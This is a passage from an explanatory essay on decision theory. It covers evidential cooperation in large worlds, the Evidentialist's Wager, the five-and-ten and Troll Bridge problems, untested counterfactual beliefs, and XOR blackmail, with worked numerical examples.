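FDT can recommend more generosity than this. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes 1,000 identical agents who can each pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who didn't gets $1 million, and the volunteers get nothing. When all the agents have the same information, either all of them volunteer or none do, so none should. If each agent is given a serial number, CDT and EDT agents still refuse. But an agent following a version of FDT that chooses a whole policy, before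 taking her own number into account, prefers one on which a single numbered agent volunteers, since that is worth about $999,000 on average. There are 1,000 equally good policies of this kind, and FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares present it has no rule for choosing among them. If the agents do settle on one, the designated volunteer knowingly pays $1 and gets nothing back. This is self-mugging, but the loss is small and the policy looked excellent before she saw her number.

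### Cooperation across a large universe

Oesterheld's 2017 paper applies the giving game to the universe as a whole. Many theories in physics imply that the universe is vast or even infinite, or that there are many universes. If so, there are probably other agents, too far away for us to affect, who think about decisions as we do. Some of them care about what happens in places they can't reach. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal that we should promote the values of such agents, because doing so is evidence that they promote ours.

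Suppose an agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives where hardly any is left. She can reduce it a little further, which is worth 1 unit to her, or help to build a happy and inventive society, which is worth 100 units to distant agents who care about other things. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art lives in a fascinating world full of misery that she could easily relieve. Each can do far more for the other's values than for her own. If they reason alike, each has reason to expect that the other will help if she does. Oesterheld proposes that all such agents maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utility functions, with weights that give each of them the same gain.

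Nobody in ECL makes an offer or checks whether anyone else has complied. The FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* contrasts this with the usual picture of acausal trade, where agents often simulate one another and each acts on the condition that the other does. It also points out that we can't help distant agents with some of the things they want, such as eating ice cream themselves. *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* assumes that the participants have "universe-wide values", meaning that sufficiently large effects on distant places would dominate their choices.

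The correlations are probably tiny. Oesterheld is willing to suppose that 99.99% of agents don't correlate with us at all about whether to cooperate. But if that leaves a billion who do, and our cooperating makes each of them 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, we can expect 10 million more cooperators.

A larger population doesn't help in every game. If each gift of 3 goes to a single player, Ada's expected return from giving is the same whether the population is a thousand or a trillion. A larger population helps in ECL because one act can serve a value that many agents hold, so each extra cooperator benefits all of them at once. Hofstadter's donation game has the same feature.

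*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* illustrates the calculation with a toy model. An agent can take $1 for her own values, and 9,999 others who share those values are each 0.2 percentage points more likely to take theirs if she does. Taking the dollar is therefore worth about $21 to her values, counting her own dollar and about $20 from the others. Suppose there are also 10,000 agents with different values whose choices correlate with hers to the same degree, and that anyone can give up the dollar to produce $3 for the other group's values. If she gives it up, she can expect 3 × 0.002 × 10,000 = $60 for her own values. Cooperating is therefore much better for her values than taking the dollar, and it would still be better if each correlation were only a thirtieth as strong.

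More generally, let B be what the other group gains for each dollar an agent gives up. Write Q(own) for the expected number of additional cooperators, if she cooperates, among the other agents who share her values, and Q(other) for the same number among agents with different values. Cooperating is better when

```
B × Q(other)  >  1 + Q(own)
```

In the example both numbers are about 20, which is large enough that the 1 for her own dollar hardly matters. The size of the individual correlations therefore hardly matters either. The result depends on how strongly she correlates with agents who have different values compared with agents who share hers.

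### Agents who do the reverse

Contrarians could undermine this calculation, because each distant agent who is more likely to defect when we cooperate reduces Q(other). Oesterheld doesn't find this objection convincing. Suppose you think that 0.1% of the agents who have considered ECL cooperate, and you then learn that one of them, picked at random, does. You would presumably raise your estimate a little, whereas a negative correlation would require you to lower it. There may be a few agents who reason as we do and then do the opposite, but there is little reason to expect evolution to produce them.

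An agent also couldn't easily gain by turning herself into a contrarian, who does the opposite of what the others do. She would have to cooperate whenever they defect. If her choice wasn't already correlated with theirs, she could simply defect without becoming a contrarian. If it was, her decision to become a contrarian would be evidence that they are becoming contrarians too.

A large group also can't consist entirely of opposites, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always agree. Covariance measures how much two choices move together, and for a yes-or-no choice it lies between −1/4 and 1/4. Oesterheld shows that among *n* agents the average covariance between pairs can't be lower than −1/(4(*n* − 1)). With a million agents, the average agent's covariances with all the others therefore add up to at least −0.25, but they could add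 up to almost 250,000.

The limit applies to the average agent, and a particular agent may be worse off. Suppose everyone who reasons about the giving game belongs to one of two camps, containing 70% and 30% of them, that always make opposite choices. Then r − s is 0.4 for members of the larger camp, who should give, but −0.4 for members of the smaller camp, for whom giving would be a serious mistake. The average over everyone is 0.16, and no other division into two large camps would make it negative. This offers some reassurance to someone who has no idea which camp she is in, if she may treat herself as a random member of the population, but philosophers disagree about when that is allowed.

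### The Evidentialist's Wager

Large numbers of correlated agents might matter even to someone who doubts EDT. William MacAskill and colleagues argued in 2021 that people unsure which decision theory is right should weigh each theory's advice by how likely the theory is to be correct and how much is at stake according to that theory. If there are many correlated agents, far more is at stake according to EDT than according to CDT, so even someone who thinks EDT is probably wrong should usually do what it recommends. They called this argument the Evidentialist's Wager.

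In a medical version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and the opaque box holds either ten doses or none. According to CDT, taking both boxes saves one more life. According to EDT, taking only the opaque box saves about nine more. If a life counts the same under both theories, you should take only the opaque box when your credence in EDT is above 10%. Suppose you are one of 1,000 people facing this choice, they all choose as you do, and you care about all their patients. Taking only the opaque box then saves about 9,000 more lives according to EDT, while taking both still saves only one more according to CDT, so a credence in EDT of about 0.011% is enough to favor taking only the opaque box.

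This extends the self-mugging worry to agents who hardly believe in correlation-based reasoning. Someone who is 99.9% sure of CDT leaves the dose behind even though she is nearly certain that doing so wastes a dose that would save a life. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* concedes that the objection has force against anyone who takes ECL seriously only because of such a wager, but argues that very high confidence in CDT is unjustified.

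The wager also depends on the distant agents sharing your values. One critic has objected that some of them could be evil twins, who reason as you do but want the opposite. When you make the choice that serves your values, your good twins do the same, and your evil twins make the choice that serves theirs. If you think evil twins are as likely to outnumber good twins as the reverse, and by the same margin, the expected distant benefits and harms cancel, leaving only the doses in front of you at stake.

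In a follow-up, the same critic considers the reply that EDT would then tell you to find out which twins are more common, since any answer would break the tie. But your twins investigate too. Suppose 60% of them are good and 40% are evil. The good twins then learn that they are in the majority, and the evil twins learn that they are in the minority. Once the two groups have different evidence, their choices are no longer linked, and each takes one box for its own purposes. Before you investigate, you have as much to fear as to hope for from the answer, so being able to investigate doesn't by itself restore the high stakes.

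Yet even the slightest evidence either way, including evidence you get by accident, also stops your choices from being correlated with those of your evil twins, while they stay correlated with those of your good twins. The wager then applies again. This argument assumes perfect twins who receive exactly mirrored evidence. If the correlations are looser, a small clue might leave the evil twins' choices almost as closely correlated with yours as before.

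The critic ends up preferring the simpler answer that the odds aren't even. Evolution plausibly gives many agents broadly similar values, and it is hard to think of a process that would produce more minds with our values reversed than minds that share them.

### Whether correlated agents share your values

That answer helps the wager but is awkward for ECL. The wager is strongest if the agents who choose as you do also share your goals. ECL requires correlated agents with different goals, because you have nothing to trade with someone who already shares yours.

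In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that ECL should change what humans or early AI systems do, and sketches a model of decision-making on which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. In the toy model with $3 gains, cooperation stops paying once an agent's correlation with the other group falls below about 35% of her correlation with her own. Below that, she would give up more of her own side's money than she could expect the other side to send back.

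Jim Buhler's earlier essay, *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), gives one reason to expect such a gap. (Buhler no longer stands by all of it and credits DiGiovanni with a better version of the same case.) Two agents who accept the same decision theory won't necessarily decide alike. They must also have seen similar evidence and process it in similar ways. A person's conclusions can shift with her mood or with who explains the argument to her. Alice's choice in a prisoner's dilemma after lunch is much more likely to match her own choice before lunch than that of a superrational stranger from another galaxy. Agents who match so closely usually do so because they have a shared origin, such as common genes or experiences, which tends to give them shared values as well.

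The fragility of these links doesn't settle the matter. If a change of mood can break the connection between Alice and her earlier self, it also weakens her links to agents who share her values, and the relative strength of her links to the two groups is what matters. Buhler also treats two agents' decisions as either linked or not, mainly for simplicity, whereas ECL can work with many faint correlations. The argument from shared origins is harder to answer because it bears directly on the comparison between the groups. Even so, how large a difference ECL can tolerate depends on the gains from cooperation. If an agent can produce 100 units for others by giving up 1, as in Oesterheld's example about suffering, cooperation is worthwhile as long as her correlation with the other group is more than about 1% of her correlation with her own. Nobody has measured either correlation, and cases with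 gains of 100 to 1 may be rare.

Buhler also doubts that Alice would know whom to help. Even if she has many counterparts with different values, she would have to know what those values are and how common each is. There are many more ways to promote something nobody wants than something her counterparts do want. If she guesses badly, she has given up her own goals for nothing, and Buhler thinks she is more likely to be a "sucker" than to gain from trade. Oesterheld is more hopeful that we can find at least weak evidence about what distant agents value, for instance by studying how evolution and culture shape values.

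It may also be unclear which of another agent's options corresponds to yours. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden describes the central idea of ECL as the thought that taking action A makes it more likely that someone else takes the "analogous action" B, and considers cases where the two agents face very different decisions. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* suggests that agents with different options could still make the same abstract commitment to benefit the combined values of everyone who cooperates in this way. That deals with the mismatch between options, but Alice would still have to work out which of her own options best serves those combined values.

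### Pascal's mugging and cluelessness

Critics often compare ECL to Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward outweighs everything else an agent cares about. Oesterheld replies that ECL multiplies small numbers by large ones in a less worrying way. If a box holds a million balls, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue, it almost certainly contains plenty of blue balls. Similarly, if each distant agent's choice has a small and mostly independent chance of going with yours, many of them almost certainly do.

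The reply depends on the chances being independent. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* accepts that ECL would be a mugging if you had a low probability of influencing all the distant agents and a high probability of influencing none, but considers this view unlikely unless it comes from great confidence in CDT. But some of the uncertainty does seem to have this form. We don't know whether minds that evolved separately reach the same conclusions about cooperation for the same reasons, and the answer is largely the same for all of them, so adding more agents doesn't average out the uncertainty. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that they do is taking an ordinary gamble, though the comparison with Pascal's mugging would be fair if the chance were one in a billion.

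An infinite universe makes the sums even harder. With infinitely many copies of an agent, a policy that gains each copy $1 and a policy that gains each copy $2 both have infinite totals, so standard arithmetic treats them as equal. The FAQ mentions several ways to rank the second policy higher, but says that no account of infinite ethics is fully satisfactory. It describes this as a problem for everyone, not especially for ECL. That seems a little generous to ECL, since a very large universe is one of its two main ingredients.

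The last objection is that we are clueless about what our choices indicate. In a universe with enough strange agents, cooperating might correlate with events we can't imagine, which could be good or bad on any scale. According to the FAQ, the same is true of every other choice, including ignoring ECL and working on farm animal welfare, so the problem isn't specific to ECL. Another form of the objection is that we should act as if distant correlations didn't exist, because only then would we know what to do. The FAQ rejects this because it is itself a wager, and accepting it would commit us to many other uncomfortable wagers.

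These replies show at most that ECL is no worse off than other plans for doing good, and DiGiovanni thinks those plans have problems too. *The Learning Trap* summarises this wider argument as the claim that our understanding of long-run consequences is too coarse for us to compare our options, so impartial altruism can no longer guide our choices.

Ada had no idea whether hopping went with more donations or fewer, so she treated the two possibilities as equally likely, they cancelled out, and she walked. Similarly, if an act saves one life and also has a 50% chance of an enormous distant benefit and a 50% chance of an equally enormous harm, its expected value is exactly one life. But if no particular probabilities are justified, the expected value can't be calculated. One could then set aside, or "bracket", the effects one is clueless about and decide on the rest. DiGiovanni doubts that a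 verdict reached this way has as much weight as the verdict in the 50/50 case.

Bracketing would at least stop Ada from mugging herself over distant agents. Her own loss is clear, and with the correlations set aside she has nothing to weigh against it, so she keeps her money. An agent who puts a precise number on every correlation can still mug herself, depending on the number. In the toy model with $3 gains, she keeps the dollar if she puts her correlation with the other group at 34% of her correlation with her own group, and gives it away if she puts it at 36%.

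## When nothing tests a belief about an action not taken

An agent who keeps her dollar because she puts a correlation at 34% never sees what happens when she gives it away. Most choices are similar, because an agent has to compare the act she takes with acts she doesn't take, but she learns from experience mostly about the acts she takes. A false belief about the others can last forever and keep her choosing an act that makes no sense, even if nobody is trying to exploit her.

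### Acts with probability zero

Suppose Ada knows herself so well that she is certain she will hop to work tomorrow. Spohn's objection then applies to her, because to value walking, EDT has to divide by zero:

```
P(outcome | walk)  =  P(outcome and walk) / P(walk)  =  0 / 0
```

Ada can fill the gap with a guess, and the laws of probability allow any guess, including that her boss would fire her for walking into work instead of hopping. If she believes this, she hops, and because she never walks in, she never learns that her boss doesn't care.

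People are rarely this certain about themselves, but a computer program might be. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) points out that a deterministic program with an accurate enough description of itself and its surroundings assigns probability zero to every action it won't take.

Adding a little uncertainty doesn't help much. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two acts and would take the better one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Suppose the worse act pays $5, the better one pays $10, and damaged circuits cost $1,000. Given that the agent takes the better act, it should expect to lose $990, so EDT recommends taking the $5. The agent's belief that it takes the $10 only when its circuits are damaged is accurate, but only because the agent acts on that belief.

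Betting arguments, which philosophers often use to show that beliefs are unreasonable, also lose their force here, because a bet on what happens if Ada walks pays nothing on days when she hops. If she walks one day in a hundred and misjudges the result by $10, a bookmaker can expect to win about 10 cents a day from her, but he can't win anything if she never walks.

Theories that ignore correlation have a version of this problem too. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment, weights each by a prior, and maximizes its expected reward. AIXI treats itself as separate from its environment, so it doesn't reason about copies of itself. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, however foolish, some prior makes AIXI follow that policy as long as its expected reward stays above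 a small threshold. This "dogmatic prior" puts most of its weight on a world that behaves normally until the agent departs from the policy, after which the agent never receives any reward again.

Ada could be dogmatic in the same way. Suppose each day is actually worth 0.5 to her if she hops and 1 if she walks, but she is 99% sure that walking even once would make that day and every later day worth 0. She then expects at most 0.01 a day from walking, so she hops. Her hopping days go the same whether or not her belief about walking is true, so they give her no reason to revise the 99%.

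### The five-and-ten problem

Leike and Hutter deliberately build the false belief into the prior, but in the five-and-ten problem an agent reaches something very similar by valid logic.

The agent can take $5 or $10 and cares only about money. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant present a version in *Embedded Agency* (2019) in which the agent and its universe are both short programs, and the agent knows the source code of both:

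```
Agent:     search for proofs of "if I take 5, I get x; if I take 10, I get y"
           if a proof turns up with x > y, take 5
           otherwise, take 10

Universe:  pay whatever amount the agent takes
```

If the agent searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though the proof seems impossible because $10 is more than $5.

The reason is Löb's theorem, which applies to formal systems that can do arithmetic and reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "a proof of P would make P true", it can prove P. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. Taking P to be a contradiction shows that any system proving its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

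Now let P be the sentence "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent finds it, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the $5.
2. The universe pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10. In logic, "if X, then Y" counts as true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. A proof of P would therefore make P true. The agent's formal system can establish this, because it has both programs to examine.
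5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P. The agent eventually finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent has mugged itself for $5. It has made no logical error, and more thinking won't help, because it found the proof by thinking for longer.

The result depends on the agent's design, since this agent acts on a proof that favours the $5 and takes the $10 only by default. *Embedded Agency* also considers an agent that looks for any proof about what its acts lead to, trying short proofs first. In this simple universe it takes the $10, because the genuine proof is very short. But in a universe that is harder to predict, the genuine proof is longer while the spurious one stays about the same length, so the agent finds the spurious one first. Uncertainty about the situation often doesn't help either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can still reason the same way about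 the 95% case.

CDT avoids this problem easily. It substitutes "10" for the agent's act in the universe program, leaves everything else unchanged, and calculates a payment of $10. But the same method makes it defect against its own copy. FDT avoids both losses if it already has a map of what depends on the agent's procedure, but an agent that had to work out that map by proving things about itself could still run into the problem that CDT avoids.

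### Troll Bridge

Another solution, the "chicken rule", stops the agent from proving what it will do. If the agent ever proves that it won't take some action, it takes that action at once. A consistent agent with this rule can't prove in advance that it will leave the $10, so it can't use that fact to prove that the $10 is worthless.

Demski's post *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem in which the chicken rule causes trouble. An agent gains 10 if it crosses a bridge safely, gets 0 if it stays off, and loses 10 if a troll blows up the bridge. The troll does so if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the probabilistic version, the agent gives probability zero to anything its logic refutes. It normally takes the act with the higher expected utility, but the chicken rule makes it cross if it has given crossing probability zero. Crossing for a dumb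 reason means crossing because of this rule.

A consistent agent never triggers the rule, so the bridge is safe for it. The agent can't be certain that it is consistent, but if it thought the chance of this was 99%, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. Yet an EDT agent that respects proofs doesn't cross.

Let Q be "if I cross, I get −10", and suppose the agent's logic proves Q but the agent crosses anyway. The agent believes what it has proved, so it values crossing at −10, which is worse than staying. It can only have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. Therefore, if Q is provable, Q is true. By Löb's theorem, the logic proves Q, and the agent becomes certain that crossing ends in an explosion.

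The agent would stay off the bridge even if the penalty for an explosion were only 0.000001. Crossing would then be worthwhile as long as the chance of a safe bridge was above one in ten million, so caution doesn't explain the agent's choice.

Demski compares the problem to the smoking lesion. An inconsistency in the agent's logic corresponds to the gene, since it would both make the agent cross and cause the harm. The tickle defence let Susan smoke because she could check for the urge. This agent would have to check that its own logic is consistent, but by Gödel's theorem it can't prove this. Demski has defended EDT against other cases of this kind, but says those defences fail here.

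Some readers of the post think the agent's reasoning is sane. Their view has some merit for an agent that crosses only after proving that crossing is best, because the proof would require the agent to prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski accepts that not crossing is understandable for that agent, but not for one that can weigh risks.

A chess example illustrates the reasoning he objects to. A player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She thinks only weak players endanger their queens, infers that she would botch the next three moves, and plays something else. This might be sensible if she had independent evidence that she was playing badly that day, but it makes no sense if the move looks bad only because making it would show she is a bad player.

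A realistic agent might never find the proof. The argument can be adapted to an agent with a limited search, but only with extra assumptions about which proofs the agent will find. One could also change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they allow sentences that refer to themselves, and offers two that avoid this. Löb's theorem requires an agent to believe the consequences of its beliefs, believe that it has those beliefs, and believe whatever its logic proves. A logic that keeps self-reference but avoids the theorem must weaken at least one of these conditions, and all of them seem reasonable for an ideal reasoner.

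Demski doesn't expect such trolls to be common. The example is still a problem for EDT as a general theory, because the agent's certainty doesn't come from a strange prior or from misleading data.

### Correlations that no fact settles

In the five-and-ten problem, we can at least see from outside that the $10 is worth $10, but there may be no correct answer about how one agent's choice correlates with another's.

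One researcher on acausal trade argues this with two programs, Alice and Bob, about to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each has the other's source code, but neither can work out what the other will do. Alice notices that they have a similar structure, which suggests that they will act alike. Suppose she concludes that Bob will cooperate with 90% probability if she does and with 30% probability if she doesn't. The game will test only one of these figures. If Alice defects, there is no further fact about what Bob would have done if she had cooperated, because each program only ever had one possible output.

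Many other counterfactual questions do have answers. To find out how the planets would move if gravity were twice as strong, we can change a number and redo the calculation. We can't do this to find out whether Fermat's Last Theorem would still be true if some digit of π were different, because changing the digit would change the mathematics we calculate with.

Agents can still become very good at predicting mathematical facts, including what programs do. They pick up rules of thumb, keep the ones that predict well, and drop the rest. They also use these rules to form beliefs about what would follow from acts that nobody takes, but errors in those beliefs are much less likely to be corrected. Two agents could therefore agree about every fact they can check and still disagree forever about correlations.

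Suppose Alice could make a commitment that lowers her payoff by 1, and that Bob's cooperation would raise it by 3. Using her rules of thumb, she estimates that committing would make him 20 percentage points more likely to cooperate. That is worth only 0.6 to her, so she doesn't commit. Bob, using his own rules, estimates that her committing would make him 90 points more likely to cooperate, which would be worth 2.7 to her. He is surprised when she doesn't commit, and they both miss out. Neither learns anything about who was right, because both estimates were about what would happen if she committed, so they could go on like this indefinitely.

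Overestimates are easier to correct if the agents can see each other. If Alice committed because she expected too much of Bob, she would see him defect. But the distant agents in ECL never observe one another, so an agent who gives up her own goals because she overestimates the correlation cannot find out that she was wrong.

A theorem in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also suggests this. It concerns learning agents that predict their own actions along with everything else and choose as EDT recommends. If the truth is among the hypotheses they start with, their predictions converge on it. But the theorem guarantees only that each agent's policy ends up close to the best response to its own subjective beliefs, including its beliefs about its correlation with others. The guarantee doesn't cover a separate equilibrium that the paper defines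 using the true similarities between agents.

They also give a reason to think these beliefs aren't completely arbitrary. A universe with similar agents takes less information to describe than one with dissimilar agents, so an agent that favours simple hypotheses will expect some correlation between its own policy and its surroundings. But Alice can't work out from this whether the figure for Bob is 20 points or 90. Simplicity also depends on the language of the description, and Leike and Hutter get their dogmatic priors by choosing an unusual one.

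The researcher who invented Alice and Bob isn't very pessimistic, because some rules of thumb may be so useful that all powerful reasoners find them. The researcher estimates about a 20% chance that superintelligent agents who only want to coordinate would fail for this reason.

### Proofs, talk and pooled experience

Suppose Alice tells Bob, "If you say 'coconut', I will cooperate." Bob learns only that her program produces that sentence. He still has to use his own rules of thumb to judge what her program would do if he said "coconut", and his rules may differ from hers.

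They could also rely on proofs. *Math for AI safety* describes FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. When two FairBots meet, a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and they find it. The same theorem that costs one agent $5 thus lets other agents cooperate without being copies of each other or being open to exploitation. But Alice isn't a FairBot, and to decide whether to become one, she has to estimate how Bob would respond if she did, which is the kind of estimate they disagree about.

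Another proposal is to settle the disagreement by comparing the rules of thumb themselves. Logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted, works like a market in which many simple traders bet on such statements and the successful ones gain influence. Alice and Bob could each contribute their most successful traders to a joint market. Running all of their traders in one market from the start, on everything either has observed, would be better but take more computation. They would then use the correlations the market implies.

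This seems more principled than splitting the difference between 20 and 90, because it gives more weight to rules that have predicted well. But that weight is based on questions with answers, and the agents have to trust that the rules' success carries over to questions without them. The pooled result also depends on each trader's initial influence. And if the market learns too much, it may reveal what Bob will actually do, and then Alice's choice gives her no further evidence about him.

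### Trying things at random

The usual remedy for untested beliefs is to have the agent occasionally choose an act at random, which researchers call epsilon-exploration. In a repeated five-and-ten problem, an agent that takes the $10 on a few random occasions learns that doing so pays $10. If it then takes the $5 in only 1% of rounds, exploration costs it an average of 5 cents a round. Alice would similarly learn that Bob reciprocates if she sometimes committed at random.

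Exploration can test a belief about an action not otherwise taken, but only if the agent cannot predict when it will explore. Otherwise it can treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about the others. Exploration can also disrupt a working arrangement. For instance, if Alice defects at random, Bob may stop cooperating.

An agent can learn the wrong lesson even from unpredictable exploration. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who wouldn't steal. The agent might profit from rare, random thefts, because the interviewer can't foresee them or doesn't think a one-off theft worth punishing. But if the agent concluded that stealing is profitable and made it a policy, it wouldn't get the job.

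Exploration also can't measure the correlations that matter to EDT, for the same reason that Ada would learn nothing about her own decisions by letting a coin choose her hopping days. Exploration can show Alice how Bob responds to what he sees her do, but not how closely his reasoning follows hers.

Exploration doesn't get an agent across the Troll Bridge either, since the troll can count a random crossing as a dumb one. Demski reports, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent based on logical induction may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then find the Löbian argument and never choose to cross again. A simple learning agent that doesn't reason about proofs can do better, because it keeps crossing if it starts out expecting the crossing to go well.

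In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) propose a more selective kind of testing. Their agent faces a long series of decisions and considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an act and promises a reward. In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed the rewards it gets, on average. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards fall further and further short of the promises.

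An agent that always took the $5 would break this rule. The hypothesis "take the $10 and get $10" predicts a higher payoff in every round, and the prediction is correct whenever the agent tests it. The agent therefore has to raise its estimate to $10, and it can earn that much on average only by taking the $10 almost every time. The theory doesn't need payoffs for untaken acts and leaves them undefined.

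The guarantee holds only in the long run, so it doesn't help an agent that faces a decision once. It also doesn't determine what happens when such agents play against each other. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the agents can settle on any of a wide range of outcomes in which each player does at least as well as it could guarantee by itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, these outcomes include full cooperation, but also arrangements barely better than mutual defection.

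### Paying to learn about correlations

Beliefs about correlations can be this badly wrong, and Finnveden finds in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that an EDT agent will sometimes pay for evidence to improve them, though not always the evidence one would expect. He assumes that agents cannot predict or observe each other's choices, so the only link between them is that they may be running similar algorithms.

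When the agents are in the same position, the results are unsurprising. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and each can look up whether a claim is true, with both answers equally likely. If the claim is true, Alice's paying makes Bob 50 percentage points more likely to pay. If it is false, her paying makes him only 10 points more likely to. Paying regardless is worth 0.3 × $3 − $1 = −$0.10 to her. Looking first and paying only if the claim is true is worth 0.5 × (0.5 × $3 − $1) = $0.25, so she looks if looking costs less than 25 cents.

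The result is stranger when the evidence runs in a circle. Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Carol's, and Carol's is evidence about Alice's, but not the other way around. Each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice has no reason to send money to Bob, because that is evidence that Bob sends money to Carol. She sends it to Carol, whose position relative to Alice is the same as Alice's relative to Bob, because that is evidence that Bob sends money to Alice.

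Now suppose each of these links is either perfect or absent, with equal probability, and that for 10 cents Alice can find out about one of them. She can make her gift to Carol depend on what she learns:

| Alice's policy | Expected cost | Expected receipts | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send without checking | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Send only if her choice is evidence about Bob's | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
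| Send only if Carol's choice is evidence about hers | $0.60 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

If Alice adopts the middle policy, that is evidence that Bob adopts it too, and he then sends her nothing whenever he finds that he has no link to Carol. The policy looks natural because Alice's only reason to send money is her link to Bob. Under the last policy, Bob checks whether Alice's choice is evidence about his, and he sends her money exactly when her choice made a difference to what she should expect of him.

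So Alice would pay to learn whose choices are evidence about hers. But she gives only because she thinks her own choice is evidence about Bob's, and she would not pay to learn whether it is. Finnveden calls this conclusion "quite wild" and remains puzzled by it. It seems to imply that an agent should go with her first instinct about whom she is correlated with and never think about it again. He considers that not quite right, but closer to the truth than he had expected. If the conclusion holds, an EDT agent in an asymmetric situation may have no incentive to correct the belief that determines whether giving is worthwhile.

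What Alice's evidence is about also matters. She might learn an ordinary fact, such as that Bob runs a different algorithm from hers. Or she might already know both algorithms and be unsure only what correlation to infer from them. In that case, Finnveden suggests treating the evidence as being about what she would conclude after enough reflection, but expects this to raise all kinds of problems. If no fact settles the correlation, Bob could reach a different conclusion on reflection.

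An agent that can rewrite itself has to decide which correlations its successor should act on. Finnveden imagines that Alice and Bob each choose a program to play for them in a game where each side can pay $1 to give the other $10. One program always defects. The other cooperates if its own choice is good enough evidence about the other side's program. Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will pick this second program. If she picked it too, it would cooperate, because it would calculate the expected gain as 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4. But by assumption, her choice of program gives her no evidence about which program Bob picks or what it does. She expects cooperation only to cost her $1, so she picks the program that defects.

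Finnveden expects that, in general, an EDT agent would want its successor to benefit the agents that the original agent was correlated with when it made the change, and to ignore any new correlations. The successor would still look for evidence about the old correlations, so it could correct a mistake about an ordinary fact, such as which algorithm Bob was running. But if the original agent made a mistake in how it inferred correlations from such facts, the successor could inherit that mistake and keep making sacrifices for agents who were never going to do anything in return.

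## Letters that extract money by carrying news

Agents with mistaken beliefs about correlations can lose money even when no one is trying to take it. In a problem called XOR blackmail, a blackmailer extracts money from an EDT agent whose beliefs are all correct.

Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, consider XOR blackmail a fatal counterexample to EDT. Suppose Ada has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts whether Ada would pay $1,000 if asked to by letter. The predictor sends the letter only if either the house has termites or Ada will pay, but not both (logicians call this "XOR"). The letter explains all of this. The predictor didn't put the termites there and isn't threatening Ada, so, as Yudkowsky remarks in *termite dilemma*, this isn't what people normally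 mean by blackmail.

Suppose the predictor never errs, the chance of termites is 1%, and a letter arrives. Ada follows EDT and reasons as follows:

```
If I pay, there are no termites, and I lose       $1,000
If I refuse, there are termites, and I lose   $1,000,000
```

She pays. But the comparison looks different before any letter arrives:

| | Ada would pay | Ada would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Termites (1%)** | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000,000 |
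| **No termites (99%)** | Letter, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses nothing |
| **Average loss** | $10,990 | $10,000 |

Being someone who pays changes when Ada gets a letter, but not the chance that her house has termites. It never makes her better off, and 99% of the time it costs her $1,000.

The average difference of $990 is small only because the predictor asks for little. Ada would pay any amount below $1,000,000. In the original version by Soares and Fallenstein, a stock-trading AI system estimates a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the letter's sender demands $100 million. A system that pays loses $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for one that refuses.

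CDT, FDT and UDT agents all refuse. A CDT agent reasons that paying can't remove termites, so refusing saves her $1,000 whether or not she has them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that, if asked what would have happened if she had paid, she would have to describe a perfect predictor making a mistake. An FDT agent would say that the letter wouldn't have come, because in her model the letter depends on her decision procedure but the termites don't. A UDT agent compares the two policies by its prior and prefers an expected loss of $10,000 to one of $10,990.

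The defences that let Susan smoke don't help Ada, because however well she knows herself, the letter still links the termites to what she does. MIRI's *New paper* (2017), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Levinstein and Soares's work, says that no modification of this kind can save EDT in this case. Ada could escape if she were certain she would refuse, since EDT then couldn't evaluate paying. But someone would first have to work out the right answer and convince her she would choose it.

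### Ahmed's defence of EDT

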